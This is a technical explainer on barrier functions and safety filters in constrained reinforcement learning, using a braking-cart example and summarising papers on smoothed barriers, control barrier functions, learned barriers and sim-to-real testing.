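A numerical solver can shorten any step that would take it out of the permitted region, but a simulated cart can't. At 4 m/s, with steps of 0.1 seconds, the cart moves 0.4 m per step, so it can be 39 cm from the wall at one step and past it at the next. In that run, the last penalty before the crash is 0.09. If the cart had started 38 cm closer to the wall, its last gap would have been 1 cm and its last penalty 0.46, although its behaviour would have been just as dangerous.

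The inverse barrier is worse in this respect. Its last penalty is 0.03 at 39 cm from the limit, 1 at 1 cm and 10 at 1 mm. Averaged over all starting positions, the last penalty of an unbraked cart is 0.19 with the logarithmic barrier and infinite with the inverse one, so a network that learns to predict this average has no finite value to converge to. Zhang, Peng and colleagues warn more generally that a barrier's value can change abruptly between time steps near a limit, which makes the weights of the policy network and of the network that predicts long-run cost prone to diverge. To address this, they build the barrier's slope into the policy's command, where it acts like a force that pushes the system away from the limit.

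Like the 1/x penalty, the logarithmic barrier ignores speed. At 4 m/s with a gap of 1 m, even the strongest brakes can't prevent a collision, but the penalty is still zero. It becomes positive only in the last quarter of a second, or two to three steps, before the crash. Training adds up penalties over the run, so this late penalty still counts against the earlier decision not to brake, but it comes barely earlier than a flat penalty would. A barrier that includes speed avoids this delay, and control barrier functions are the usual way to build one.

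A barrier can make crashing more attractive. An unbraked cart incurs about 0.25 points of barrier penalty on its way to the wall, and then the run ends. A cart that has stopped 10 cm short incurs 0.23 points on every step until the run ends, which adds up to 23 points if the run continues indefinitely and γ = 0.99. The best safe policy is then to stop a metre short, where the barrier penalty is zero. Stopping there loses three points with the weakest brakes, so the flat penalty for a crash has to exceed 2.75 points instead of two to deter crashing. The engineer can avoid the problem by ending the run when the cart stops, or by raising the crash penalty along with the barrier.

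### Barriers that stay finite past the limit

A network with random starting weights usually violates some limits, so training tends to begin where the logarithm is undefined. Capping the penalty gives it a value there, but Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Log Barrier Function* that this also removes the slope needed to move the policy back within the limits. If every violation has the same penalty of 10, slightly reducing a violation doesn't lower the penalty, so the limit may have no effect on training.

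They use a logarithm that continues as a straight line. For a gap of x and a weight of μ, the smoothed barrier is

- −μ ln(x), if x ≥ μ²;
- −μ ln(μ²) + μ − x/μ, if x < μ².

The line has the same value and slope as the curve where they meet. With μ = 0.1, the change comes at 1 cm, and from there on each further centimetre costs 0.1 points, on either side of the wall. (The paper puts μ in the denominator, so a larger value there means a weaker barrier inside the limit and a steeper line outside it.)

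Kim, Lee and Park (2024), in *A Learning Framework for Diverse Legged Robot Locomotion Using Barrier-Based Style Rewards*, use a relaxed barrier, which continues as a parabola below a chosen distance δ:

- −μ ln(x), if x > δ;
- −μ ln(δ) + (μ/2) × [((x − 2δ)/δ)² − 1], if x ≤ δ.

The table above uses δ = 10 cm. A smaller δ makes the parabola steeper and brings back the abrupt changes of the original logarithm. The parabola keeps getting steeper past the limit, so it penalises large violations disproportionately, whereas the straight line adds the same penalty for every extra centimetre.

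Finite barriers solve the problem of infeasible starts, but a large enough reward can outweigh them. An ordinary logarithmic barrier exceeds any finite reward if the state gets close enough to the limit, which is what made barriers attractive to optimisers. The relaxed barrier in the table adds a penalty of only 0.38 points at the limit, so a reward of half a point would outweigh it.

### A barrier on the expected cost

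Interior-point Policy Optimization, which Liu, Ding and Liu introduced in *IPO* (2019), puts the barrier somewhere else. It applies the logarithm to the policy's expected total cost C(π), and the distance that matters is the unspent part of the cost budget d:

maximise J(π) + (1/t) × ln(d − C(π)),

where 1/t plays the role of μ. In practice, the program runs the current policy, estimates its reward and cost from those runs, and takes a step uphill on this objective, with PPO's usual objective in place of J.

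The barrier acts like a Lagrange multiplier, but its weight depends on the policy's current cost C, so it doesn't lag behind as a Lagrange multiplier can. Its slope with respect to C is 1/(t(d − C)), where d is the budget. With t = 20 and d = 0.25, the slope is 0.25 when C is 0.05, 1 when C is 0.2, and 5 when C is 0.24.

If the best policy is strictly within its budgets, the barrier changes the best achievable value by at most m/t, where m is the number of constraints. With one constraint and t = 20, this bound is 0.05 points. A larger t tightens the bound but also makes the barrier steeper near the budget (*CSPO*, 2026). Liu and colleagues suggest a binary search for a suitable t. *CLARA*, a follow-up by the same group, adjusts t during training and guarantees policy improvement, which the original method did not.

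None of this keeps individual states inside the limit, because the barrier penalty depends on how close the policy's crash rate is to the budget, not on how close the cart is to the wall. With a budget of 0.25, a policy that crashes one cart in five receives a penalty of only 0.15 points. For a critical limit, the engineer would have to make the budget very small, which makes sampling noise a problem. Suppose the budget d is 0.01, the policy really crashes in 0.5% of runs, and each batch contains 100 runs. In 39% of batches, at least one cart crashes. The measured crash rate is then at least 0.01, so the logarithm is infinite or undefined even though the policy is within its budget. With d = 0, the logarithm is undefined for every policy, including one that never crashes.

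Kim and colleagues report that earlier work that used this method on legged robots needed extra algorithms to handle violations, so they moved the barrier into the reward.

### A barrier on the predicted cost

CSAC-LB, the method that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues built on their smoothed barrier, lies between these two designs. It trains a second network, a cost critic, to predict Q, the discounted future cost of taking an action in a state. It applies the barrier to that prediction separately for each state and action.

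This accounts for speed without a formula for stopping distance. If a crash has a cost of 1, an accurate critic predicts a cost close to 1 for a cart at 1 m and 4 m/s, because the crash is only three steps away. The critic learns from observed costs, though, so some simulated carts have to crash before it can predict crashes.

The penalty depends on the excess e = Q − d. It is zero when e is negative, because Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found that even a small slope inside the limit can lead to a suboptimal policy. With their setting, the penalty is −½ ln(1 − e) for an excess between 0 and 0.75, then a straight line with a slope of 2. It therefore grows only linearly for large violations, although the paper describes the growth as exponential. The method behaves like a multiplier that varies between 0.5 and 2. If breaking the limit adds more than two points of reward per unit of excess cost,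 the penalty is too weak, so the engineer still has to put reward and cost on comparable scales.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues compared CSAC-LB with three alternatives, using five training runs for each. The first was a flat penalty of 30 points for a violation, a value Luo and Ma had tuned. The second was a Lagrange multiplier, and the third was a version of the multiplier method that averages cost over the worst half of outcomes.

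| Simulated task | Flat penalty | Multiplier | Multiplier, worst half | CSAC-LB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among obstacles | few violations, but stays at the start | learns the task, then gets worse | few violations, but stays at the start | learns the task and keeps it |
| Quadruped near 0.375 m/s | walks | stands still | walks | walks |
| Quadruped near 0.9 m/s | speeds up and falls | stands still | some runs stop with numerical errors | gallops |

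The quadruped had to save energy while keeping its speed between 80% and 120% of the target. On the goal task, the Lagrange multiplier failed because violations were rare. It drifted towards zero between violations, and the policy then risked ignoring the limit. CSAC-LB uses a barrier function instead, so it has no multiplier that can drift this way.

These results favour the barrier over only one flat penalty, and its size of 30 points may have been wrong for these tasks. On the goal task, the policy hardly moved, which suggests the penalty was too large. The fast quadruped's behaviour is harder to explain, because its reward function also deducted 800 points for a fall, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues attribute the behaviour to a local minimum. CSAC-LB also has a separate cost critic, which the flat-penalty method lacks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty's shape.

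In the journal version, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add a safeguard against underestimating the cost, because an underestimate would switch the barrier off too early. Two critics predict the cost separately, and the policy trains on the higher prediction.

### When shaping changes the best policy

A barrier penalty is a form of reward shaping, which adds terms to the reward to give more frequent feedback. These terms can teach an agent the wrong behavior. *ELLA* (2021) describes an agent that Randløv and Alstrøm trained to ride a bicycle to a goal. It learned to circle the goal because each lap earned the shaping reward again.

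Ng, Harada and Russell found in 1999 which shaping terms are harmless. As *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners* (2021) recounts, a term of the form

F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever function φ of the state the engineer chooses. *Shaping Proto-Value Functions via Rewards* (2015) gives the theorem in its stronger form, in which only terms of this kind carry the guarantee. They are safe because they cancel out. The cart would lose points as it approached the wall and get them back as it retreated, and over a long run the total would depend only on where it started.

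An ordinary barrier penalty doesn't have this form, so it can change the best policy, which may be the purpose when the limit is critical. In a simulator with nominal brakes, the best policy without a barrier stops exactly at the wall, and a shaping term that preserved this policy would speed up learning without adding any margin. If the simulator already has the weakest brakes, the barrier adds its margin to the model's, and the cart brakes from 2.1 m when 2.0 m would be enough. An engineer who trusts the pessimistic model can therefore use a small μ, or reduce it towards the end of training as an interior-point solver does.

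### Barrier-inspired rewards for running robots

Nilaksh, Ranjan and colleagues (2024), in *Barrier Functions Inspired Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning*, start from the certificate kind of barrier, a function h that is positive inside the safe set and negative outside it. Their shaped reward is

r′ = r + ḣ + ηh,

where ḣ is the rate of change of h and η is a positive constant. The program estimates ḣ from two successive states, so it needs no model of the dynamics. For a joint angle θ with limits θ_min and θ_max, they tried two functions:

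- quadratic: h = a(θ_max − θ)(θ − θ_min);
- exponential: h = a[1 − e^(b(θ − θ_max)) − e^(b(θ_min − θ))].

The quadratic version pulls a joint towards the middle of its range. The exponential version, with suitable constants, is nearly flat inside the range and drops sharply near the ends, so the joint can move more freely.

Because ḣ depends on speed, this reward avoids the logarithmic barrier's main weakness. If h is the cart's distance from the wall and η = 1, a cart 1 m away gets +1 when parked and −3 when moving towards the wall at 4 m/s. Over a run the ḣ terms largely cancel, as harmless shaping terms do, but the ηh term remains. It rewards the robot at every step for keeping its joints well inside their range, which can change the best policy.

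A certificate requires ḣ + ηh to be non-negative at every moment, but training only maximises a sum, so good scores on many steps can make up for a bad one. Joints can offset each other in the same way, because h adds up their contributions. On a 12-joint robot with the quadratic function, a joint 50% past its limit contributes −1.25, but the other 11 can contribute up to 1 each, so h can still be as high as 9.75. Nilaksh and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee safety during or after training.

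The baseline was each task's ordinary reward:

| Simulated task | Result with barrier shaping, compared with the ordinary reward |
|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 59% of the energy with the quadratic function, 79% with the exponential |
| Running humanoid | 49% of the energy for the same kinetic energy, and 1.56 times faster training, with the exponential function |
| Unitree Go1 quadruped | 78% of the energy with the exponential function |

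Across their simulated tasks, training was 1.4 to 2.8 times faster, but this is little evidence of how often a joint exceeded its limit. The running robots' ordinary reward had no term for joint angles, so the experiments compare a barrier to the absence of any penalty on that limit, and a flat penalty might have achieved some of the same gains. *CBF-RL* (2025) groups fixed penalties with barrier-inspired shaping, on the grounds that both leave the policy to discover safer actions by itself, which slows training.

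### Barriers for a walking style

Kim and colleagues use relaxed barriers to guide a legged robot's movement, including its gait, foot clearance, body height and joint angles. Each quantity has a lower and an upper bound, with a relaxed barrier of weight 0.1 at each. They wanted the robot to be able to override this guidance on difficult ground, and the penalties are correspondingly mild. For four-legged walking, body height should stay between 52 and 66 cm, with δ = 4 cm. Compared with the middle of that range, the penalty is 0.14 higher at the upper bound, 0.36 higher 4 cm above it and 0.90 higher 10 cm above it.

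Two details of the training are useful for any barrier in a reward. First, the program trains one critic on the barrier terms and another on the ordinary reward, which includes a penalty for ending a run early through a bad contact with the ground. Kim and colleagues report that this separation stops the policy from ending runs early to escape the barrier, the same failure that can teach the cart to crash. Second, the program rescales both signals to a standard size before adding them with equal weight, so a sharp barrier can't overwhelm the task reward. The rescaling also largely cancels the barriers' common weight of 0.1, so what matters is the size of each barrier relative to the others.

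Kim and colleagues set δ to between 10% and 30% of the permitted range for most quantities. Halving or doubling it made no noticeable difference to how well the robot followed speed commands in 2,000 simulated environments, but much smaller or larger values distorted the motion, for example by making the robot lift its feet too high.

The baseline was an established reward for legged robots, adjusted to favour similar step timing. Each method had ten training runs, with 100 starting conditions per policy. On flat ground, the robot with barrier rewards learned to reach a target at 1 m/s in fewer iterations, while the baseline levelled off short of the target. In a harder task, the robot had to climb steps that grew to 69 cm during training. After 3,000 iterations, the barrier policy could climb the highest steps it had met at every commanded speed from 0.3 to 1.5 m/s. The baseline failed at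 low speeds and eventually stopped moving. But the baseline had no predefined gait, so some of the improvement may come from the gait pattern rather than the barrier's shape.

### Transforming the state instead of the reward

A barrier can also change the coordinates in which the controller works. Mahmud, Abudia and colleagues (2021), in *Safety aware model-based reinforcement learning for optimal control*, replace each limited quantity x, with bounds a < 0 < A, by

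s = ln[ A(a − x) / (a(A − x)) ].

This change of variable stretches the permitted range over the whole number line. For a joint that can swing 60 degrees each way, s is 0 in the middle, 1.9 at 45 degrees, 4.8 at 59 degrees and 7.1 at 59.9 degrees, and it goes to infinity as the joint approaches the end stop. The learning problem in s has no limits and needs no penalty for violating them, because the joint stays within its range as long as the controller keeps s finite.

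Keeping s finite is the difficult part. Mahmud and colleagues give a one-variable example with dynamics ẋ = x + x²u and bounds of ±0.5. Under the control rule u = −x, the original system moves towards 1 or −1 and crosses a bound on the way. Starting from 0.1, it reaches the bound at 0.5 in about 1.7 seconds, when s becomes infinite. The transformation turns a violation into an instability, so someone still has to prove that the controller is stable.

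That proof depends on a model, because rewriting the dynamics in terms of s requires knowing how the state changes and how strongly the control input affects it. The original method assumed an exact model, and a later version learns uncertain parameters while the system runs. Mahmud and colleagues assume known dynamics but extend the method to systems whose speeds the controller can't measure and has to estimate. They compare it in simulation with an optimal controller computed offline, which tests how close the method comes to optimal control but doesn't involve a penalty.

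The set-up also places no bound on the control input, which matters for a machine with weak actuators. A cart at 1 m and 4 m/s must brake at 8 m/s² or more to stop in time. This state is recoverable with unlimited brakes, but not with the real ones, which deliver at most 6 m/s².

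## Training with control barrier functions

A control barrier function for the cart can have the same form as the earlier certificate for the weakest brakes:

h = x − v²/(2a),

where a is the deceleration that the engineer expects from full braking. As before, h is the gap to the wall minus the stopping distance.

### The condition on each action

At every step, the controller may choose only an action for which

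h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) × h(state),

where α is a constant above 0 and no greater than 1. If h starts at zero or above, the right-hand side is also zero or above, so h can't be negative at the next step. The same argument applies to every later step. After k steps, h is at least (1 − α)^k times its starting value, so it can shrink towards zero but never cross it. For the cart, this means that the gap never falls below the stopping distance.

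The argument works only if some available action meets the condition in every state where h is non-negative. The cart passes this test. If the brakes decelerate it at u during a step, then

change in h = −(1 − u/a) × distance travelled in that step.

Full braking (u = a) leaves h unchanged, which always meets the condition. Coasting (u = 0) lowers h by the whole distance travelled.

The constant α determines how early braking begins. At 4 m/s, a coasting cart travels 0.4 m in each 0.1-second step. With a = 4 m/s² and α = 1, it may coast for another step if the gap is at least 2.4 m. With α = 0.2, h may lose only a fifth of its value per step, so the cart must start braking at a gap of 4 m. The braking can be gentle at first. A cart still moving at 4 m/s with a gap of 3 m needs to brake at only 1.95 m/s².

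Using the gap alone, h = x, would be simpler but doesn't work. With α = 0.5, a cart at 4 m/s and 1 m from the wall may coast for one more step, because it covers 0.4 m and h may fall by 0.5 m. At the next step the gap is 0.6 m and may fall by only 0.3 m, so the cart would have to brake at 20 m/s². Braking changes the speed at once but the gap only later. Control engineers say that such a limit has a high relative degree. *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame, 2024) lists difficulty with such limits among the weaknesses of ordinary control barrier functions and describes variants that handle them. For the cart, including the stopping distance in h is enough.

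### Pessimistic brakes in the barrier

At a gap of 1.8 m and a speed of 4 m/s, h is +0.2 m assuming nominal brakes and −0.2 m assuming the weakest. With nominal brakes and α = 1, the condition would allow the cart to brake at about half force here. If the real brakes are the weakest, the nominal h falls by 0.2 m for every metre the cart travels under full braking. It reaches zero after one metre, and the cart hits the wall 0.8 m later.

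The proof of safety therefore covers only the dynamics the engineer assumes. With a = 4 m/s², the condition would have made the cart brake fully by the time the gap was 2 m. A pessimistic simulator with a flat penalty can teach the policy the same behaviour, but only through simulated crashes. The barrier condition identifies the unsafe action at the step when the policy takes it.

### Penalising a breach and correcting it

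A training program can use the condition in two ways. The first is to subtract a penalty in proportion to the breach. If the cart coasts at a gap of 3 m with α = 0.2, h falls by 0.4 m when it may fall by only 0.2 m, so the breach is 0.2 m. For a coasting cart, this penalty begins one second before the crash, while the logarithmic barrier penalty begins only a quarter of a second before. An action that meets the condition with room to spare earns no bonus, so it can't offset a breach elsewhere, whereas it could with the shaped reward of Nilaksh and colleagues.

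The program can also correct the action before the simulator carries it out. Such a safety filter looks for the nearest action that meets the condition:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) × h(state).

If the cart's policy selects coasting at a gap of 3 m, the filter brakes at 1.95 m/s² instead. If the policy's action already meets the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. Guerrier and colleagues explain that the continuous-time version of this problem is a quadratic program when the action enters the dynamics linearly, and that existing solvers can handle it in real time.

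### Combining the penalty and the filter

*CBF-RL* uses both during training in simulation. It treats the robot as a point whose velocity v the policy can set directly, and it requires the rate of change of h to be at least −αh, where α is now a rate per second. With g as the gradient of h, the direction in which safety increases fastest, the corrected velocity is

- v_policy, if g·v_policy ≥ −αh;
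- v_policy − (g·v_policy + αh) × g/‖g‖², otherwise.

The formula removes excess speed towards the obstacle and leaves sideways motion unchanged. It needs no solver, which matters when thousands of simulators run in parallel. For example, if α = 1 and the policy proposes moving at 1 m/s straight at an obstacle 0.5 m away, the filter reduces the speed to 0.5 m/s.

The reward gains the term

min(g·v_policy + αh, 0) + exp(−‖v_policy − v_safe‖²/σ²) − 1.

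The first part is minus the size of the breach. The rest is 0 if the filter makes no change and approaches −1 as the correction grows. In the example, with σ = 0.5, the term is −0.5 − 0.63 = −1.13. In the paper's navigation task, the program multiplies the term by 100, so the penalty would be 113 points. Progress towards the goal earns at most 20 points per step, and the penalty for a collision is only one point.

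The filter uses a continuous-time condition in a simulator that moves in steps, which introduces a small error. *CBF-RL* proves that h stays above

(1 − αΔt)^k × h₀ − m/(αΔt),

where Δt is the length of a step, h₀ is the starting value, and m is the largest error from treating h as a straight line over one step. The last term vanishes as the steps get shorter. The proof assumes that the system can change velocity instantly, which the cart can't.

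To separate the effects of the filter and the penalty, the paper tested six combinations in 1,000 random two-dimensional environments. A run succeeded if the robot reached its goal without hitting an obstacle or a wall.

| Used in training | Filter active in the test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty and filter | yes | 99.0% |
| Penalty and filter | no | 92.7% |
| Penalty only | no | 91.9% |
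| Filter only | yes | 98.8% |
| Filter only | no | 38.7% |
| Neither | no | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed, the policy trained with only a filter did worse than a policy trained without one. The filter had stopped every unsafe action before it had consequences, so training did little to discourage the policy from proposing such actions.

The penalty seems to account for most of what the policy learned about safety. When run without the filter, the policy trained with both the penalty and the filter had a success rate only 0.8 percentage points higher than the one trained with the penalty alone, a difference that could be chance in 1,000 environments. The gap was larger when random disturbances changed the robot's velocity, with success rates of 91.7% for the policy trained with both and 87.6% for the one trained with only the penalty. The filter also prevented violations during training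 and made learning faster.

*CBF-RL* concludes that the policy can run without a filter. A later test on a real humanoid robot ran without one, since noisy state estimates would have made it unreliable. In the simulated test, though, removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%. That increase is a strong reason to keep the filter for a critical limit if the machine can measure its state accurately.

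### The argument for keeping a permissive filter

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2026) recommends training and deploying the policy with the same filter, which should be the most permissive one available. The paper proves that a filter need not limit how well a policy can perform, contrary to what many researchers had assumed, if the filter is "perfect", meaning that it changes an action only when that action could take the system out of the largest set of states from which it can stay safe.

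A perfect filter leaves any always-safe policy unchanged, so that policy earns the same reward with the filter as without it. The filter also makes every other policy safe, so no filtered policy can score higher than the best safe one. A training algorithm can therefore ignore the safety limit and maximise reward in the filtered environment. If it gets within ε of the best reward there, the policy and filter together are within ε of the best safe policy. The policy needs no penalty for triggering the filter, because the filter stays in place after training.

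For the cart, a perfect filter has α = 1 and a = 4 m/s². A filter with α = 0.2 makes the cart brake from 4 m, which rules out the fastest safe policy. A filter with a = 5 m/s² would interfere even less than the perfect one, but it would let a cart with weak brakes crash. A permissive filter can therefore still use a pessimistic model. An engineer who doubts the model may still prefer a smaller α, giving up speed for extra margin.

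Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car that had to reach a goal among pillars or drive quickly around a circle inside a square wall. They built two approximate filters from a learned estimate of safety and a learned fallback policy, without using control barrier functions. One filter used the estimate directly and allowed some violations, though fewer than ordinary training or constrained policy optimization. The other simulated each proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and accepted the action only if the simulated car reached a known safe state, such as a standstill. It had no violations in five training runs on either task. Both filtered policies earned at least as much reward as the alternatives.

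The theorem assumes that every run starts in the safe set and that a perfect filter exists. The successful filter also used a simulator to look ahead, and the car it protected was itself simulated, so the test had no sim-to-real gap. On a real machine, the look-ahead would have to use a pessimistic model.

### Known barrier, uncertain dynamics

An influential early method learns the missing dynamics while the policy trains. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, start from a rough model and fit a Gaussian process to its errors. The filter then requires

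predicted h(next state) − k × uncertainty in h ≥ (1 − α) × h(state) − ε.

With k = 2, the margin covers the true dynamics with about 95% confidence. As data accumulate, the uncertainty shrinks and the filter becomes less cautious.

The filter must keep the action within the actuators' limits, and there may be no action within those limits that meets the strict condition. The slack ε relaxes the condition when this happens. The objective multiplies ε by a huge constant, such as 10¹², so the filter uses as little slack as possible. If it never needs more than ε_max, h stays above −ε_max/α with high probability. With α = 0.2, a slack of 2 cm could let the cart's h fall to −10 cm. An engineer who can bound the slack can move the barrier back by ε_max/α, but for an arbitrary h there may be no useful bound.

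Cheng and colleagues also train a second network to imitate past corrections and add its output to the policy's action. The policy then learns from the actions the system actually took. On a simulated pendulum whose model overstated the mass and length by 40%, the angle stayed within its limit of one radian throughout training. At first, the filter held the pendulum near the edge of the safe region, but by the end it no longer had to intervene. In a chain of five simulated cars, the controlled car always kept 2 m from its neighbours, while almost every trial without the barrier had a collision.

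The method assumes that someone supplies a valid h, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that finding one is hard. They also restrict h to linear functions of the state, which can make the constraint stricter than necessary. For a cart with the weakest brakes and speeds up to 4 m/s, the least restrictive valid choice of the form x − cv has c = 1 second. At 4 m/s, it keeps the cart at least 4 m from the wall, twice the distance the cart needs to stop.

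*CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026) adapts this approach to larger systems, for which Gaussian processes become impractical. It trains an ensemble of neural networks on a million recorded transitions before the policy starts to learn. Each network predicts the next state and a noise level. The filter computes h at the predicted state minus a multiple of the average noise level, and it allows slack when no action is safe. On three simulated walking and running robots with a speed limit, CAPSULE still had some violations, but fewer than three constrained methods with a budget of zero, and it earned similar rewards.

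The margin in CAPSULE has two weaknesses. It is based on the average of the networks' noise levels and ignores the differences between their predictions, so it doesn't grow when the networks disagree. The published formula also subtracts the margin from every state variable, which makes the estimate of the cart's gap pessimistic but the estimate of its speed optimistic. At a gap of 2 m and a speed of 4 m/s, h for the weakest brakes is zero. Subtracting 0.1 from both numbers leaves h almost unchanged, so the margin has almost no effect. Subtracting 0.1 from the gap and adding 0.1 to the speed lowers h to −0.2 m. Cheng and colleagues avoid this mistake by subtracting the uncertainty from h itself.

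A million transitions are also hard to collect on a real machine. At 50 control steps per second, this takes more than five and a half hours, and the data have to cover the states that the policy will later visit.

### Learning the barrier together with the policy

CRABS, the method that Luo and Ma propose, learns h as well as the dynamics. It starts with a policy that is safe but earns little reward, and a list of forbidden states. The form of the network guarantees that h is positive at the starting state and negative at every forbidden state. Training only has to ensure that h stays non-negative from one step to the next. The program then repeats four steps:

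1. It explores with noisy versions of the current policy. If the model predicts that none of the sampled actions will keep h non-negative, it uses the certified policy's action instead.
2. It fits an ensemble of dynamics models to all the data so far.
3. It searches for states where h is non-negative but some model predicts a negative h at the next step, and adjusts h to remove these counterexamples.
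4. It improves the policy's reward while searching for counterexamples in the same way.

The program also rewards h for covering a larger region. As the models become more accurate, the program can certify more states, and the policy can explore further.

Luo and Ma tested CRABS on four tasks with a pendulum or a pole on a cart, which have two to four state variables. Three of the tasks reward the policy for going near the safety limit. In one, the policy has to hold a pendulum at the largest tilt at which its motor can still balance it. CRABS had no violations in any of its four training runs per task, while earlier methods often had hundreds before they earned a decent reward. Two of those methods were also given 40,000 steps of data that included unsafe runs. However, an ordinary algorithm without safeguards eventually earned more reward than CRABS on two of the tasks.

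Learning h was important. When Luo and Ma replaced the learned h with a barrier they had designed by hand, the method earned little reward and had many violations. They suspect that the safeguard sometimes couldn't find an action that kept the system inside the hand-designed set.

A learned h can still be wrong. The safety argument holds only if the true next state lies within the range of the models' predictions, but CRABS uses only a few neural networks, which can all make the same error. The search for counterexamples can also miss some. Luo and Ma say they don't offer an end-to-end guarantee, and they found that accurate models became much harder to learn as the number of state variables grew. CRABS had no violations on four tasks, which is good evidence that it is safe for small systems, but not that it would be safe for a robot with dozens of joints.

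### Barriers that bound a probability

If the dynamics are random, the strict condition may be impossible to meet. Wang and colleagues therefore use a "soft" barrier B, which is high where the system is in danger. B is never negative, is at least 1 at every forbidden state, and is at most η at the start. Its expected value must not rise from one step to the next. The probability of ever reaching a forbidden state is then at most η, because if a larger share of runs reached a value of 1, the average of B would exceed η.

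Wang and colleagues train the barrier function B, the policy and a stochastic model of the system together. To allow for errors in the model, they measure the largest difference between the model's trajectories and the real system's, enlarge the forbidden region by that amount, and train the barrier again. On four simulated systems, including a rocket with 13 state variables, their lower bounds on the probability of staying safe ranged from 87% to 98%. In 500 test runs per system, at least 99.9% were safe.

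The bound applies to the learned model, and the proof extends it to the real system only in the limit of unlimited data that cover all states. It doesn't apply during training. The program checks the conditions only on average over sampled states, and in the experiments B sometimes rose along a run. The method assumes no sudden contacts, such as a foot hitting the ground, which excludes most walking robots.

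Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, allow the expected value of B to rise by up to c per step. If B is at most η at the start and at least ν at every forbidden state, the probability of a violation within T steps is at most

(η + cT)/ν.

The term cT weakens the bound for long runs. With η = 0.01, ν = 1 and T = 1,000, the bound is 11% if c = 0.0001, but above 100%, and therefore useless, if c = 0.001.

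The program learns the barrier function B from exploration data and uses it to correct actions. Across seven simulated tasks, including a humanoid with 376 state variables, the reported lower bounds on the probability of safety ranged from 57% to 97%. In tests, the final policies had zero cost on five of the seven tasks. Training was much less safe, with 24 to 105,113 violations per task. The bounds also call for caution because c must cover the worst state, but the printed formula for c takes the minimum over all states.

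### Finding a barrier for a large machine

Guerrier and colleagues say that constructing h is a central difficulty. It often takes expert knowledge, and the engineer rarely knows the largest safe set in advance. The machine is needlessly cautious if the chosen set is too small, and can reach a state in which no action meets the condition if the set is too large. Numerical methods can compute the largest safe set for small systems, up to about six continuous state variables according to Oh and colleagues. Guerrier and colleagues mark only three of the 13 methods in their survey's overview as deployed.

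Limits can also conflict, even if each has a valid barrier. Suppose the cart must brake at 4 m/s² to stop before the wall, but a second cart behind it will hit it if it brakes harder than 3 m/s². No action meets both conditions. A filter with slack must relax at least one of them, so the engineer must decide in advance which collision is worse and put a heavier penalty on slack in the condition that prevents it.

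Engineers can avoid some of the difficulty by defining h on a few important quantities instead of the full state. To stop a humanoid from catching its foot on a stair, *CBF-RL* uses the horizontal distance between the swinging foot and the next step's vertical face. The robot's geometry determines how joint velocities change this distance, so the method needs no model of forces. But this simple model assumes the joints reach the commanded velocities immediately. On the full robot they lag, as in the cascade systems that Rabiei and colleagues analyse, so h needs a margin for the distance the foot travels during the lag.

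## Testing a policy before it controls the real system

A policy can finish training without any violations and still crash on the real machine. For example, the cart that brakes from 1.6 m crashes when its brakes are weak. The engineer can catch many such policies beforehand by testing them under simulated dynamics that training never used, then in a more accurate simulator, then in a laboratory. The last check uses data collected while an existing safe controller runs the real system.

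*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about robot safety by whether they rest on a formal guarantee, statistical evidence or empirical evidence. Simulation tests provide empirical evidence. They can expose a dangerous policy, but passing them does not quantify the risk to the real machine.

### Dynamics held out from training

The engineer holds out some settings of the dynamics during training, then freezes the policy and tests it in those settings from many starting states. The policy's performance in the worst setting matters more than its average performance, because a good average can hide a few dangerous settings.

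The held-out dynamics should include effects that were absent from training, as well as different values of the parameters that training varied. If training used brake strengths from 4 to 6 m/s², testing at 4.3 m/s² reveals little. Testing with a 0.1-second delay shows that the policy that brakes from 2.0 m is unsafe with the weakest brakes. The test should cover both low and high speeds, because a delay omitted from training may cause crashes only at low speed.

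If the engineer raises the penalty because of test results on held-out dynamics, those dynamics have become part of training, and the final policy needs to be tested on a new set. In *SafeAPT*, Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki (2022) used simulated transfer between different dynamics to choose their method's settings, then ran the final test on a real robot arm.

This check can't reveal an effect that nobody thought of, because the engineer will have left it out of the held-out dynamics too.

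### A more accurate simulator

Training needs a fast simulator, but testing one finished policy takes far fewer steps, so the engineer can use a slower model that includes motor lag, flexible parts or more accurate contact forces. The starting states that brought the policy closest to the limit in the fast simulator are good ones to test first. Running the same sequence of actions in both simulators also shows where they diverge, which suggests what the fast one may be missing.

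The slower simulator should also use shorter time steps, because a program that checks the limit only at the end of each step can miss a violation. Suppose the cart must never enter a strip of floor 30 cm wide. At 4 m/s with steps of 0.1 seconds, it moves 40 cm per step, so in a quarter of runs it crosses the whole strip between two checks.

Two simulators can still share an error, such as a level floor where the real one slopes, and their agreement then proves nothing.

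### A laboratory stage

Car makers test cars on tracks before public roads. *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2022) applies this practice to training a four-legged robot that finds its way through furnished rooms with a camera. The robot first trains in simulated rooms with random furniture, where collisions don't matter. In the "Lab" stage, it adapts to more realistic rooms while trying not to collide, and the program calculates a guarantee for new rooms of the same kind.

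The robot has one policy that heads for the goal and a backup policy that only avoids obstacles. A network predicts how close the robot will come to an obstacle if it takes the proposed action and then behaves as safely as it can. If the predicted distance is too small, the backup policy takes over.

The guarantee covers a whole distribution of goal-seeking policies, from which the robot draws one for each run. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average success rate in new rooms is at least

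measured rate − √[ (KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N ],

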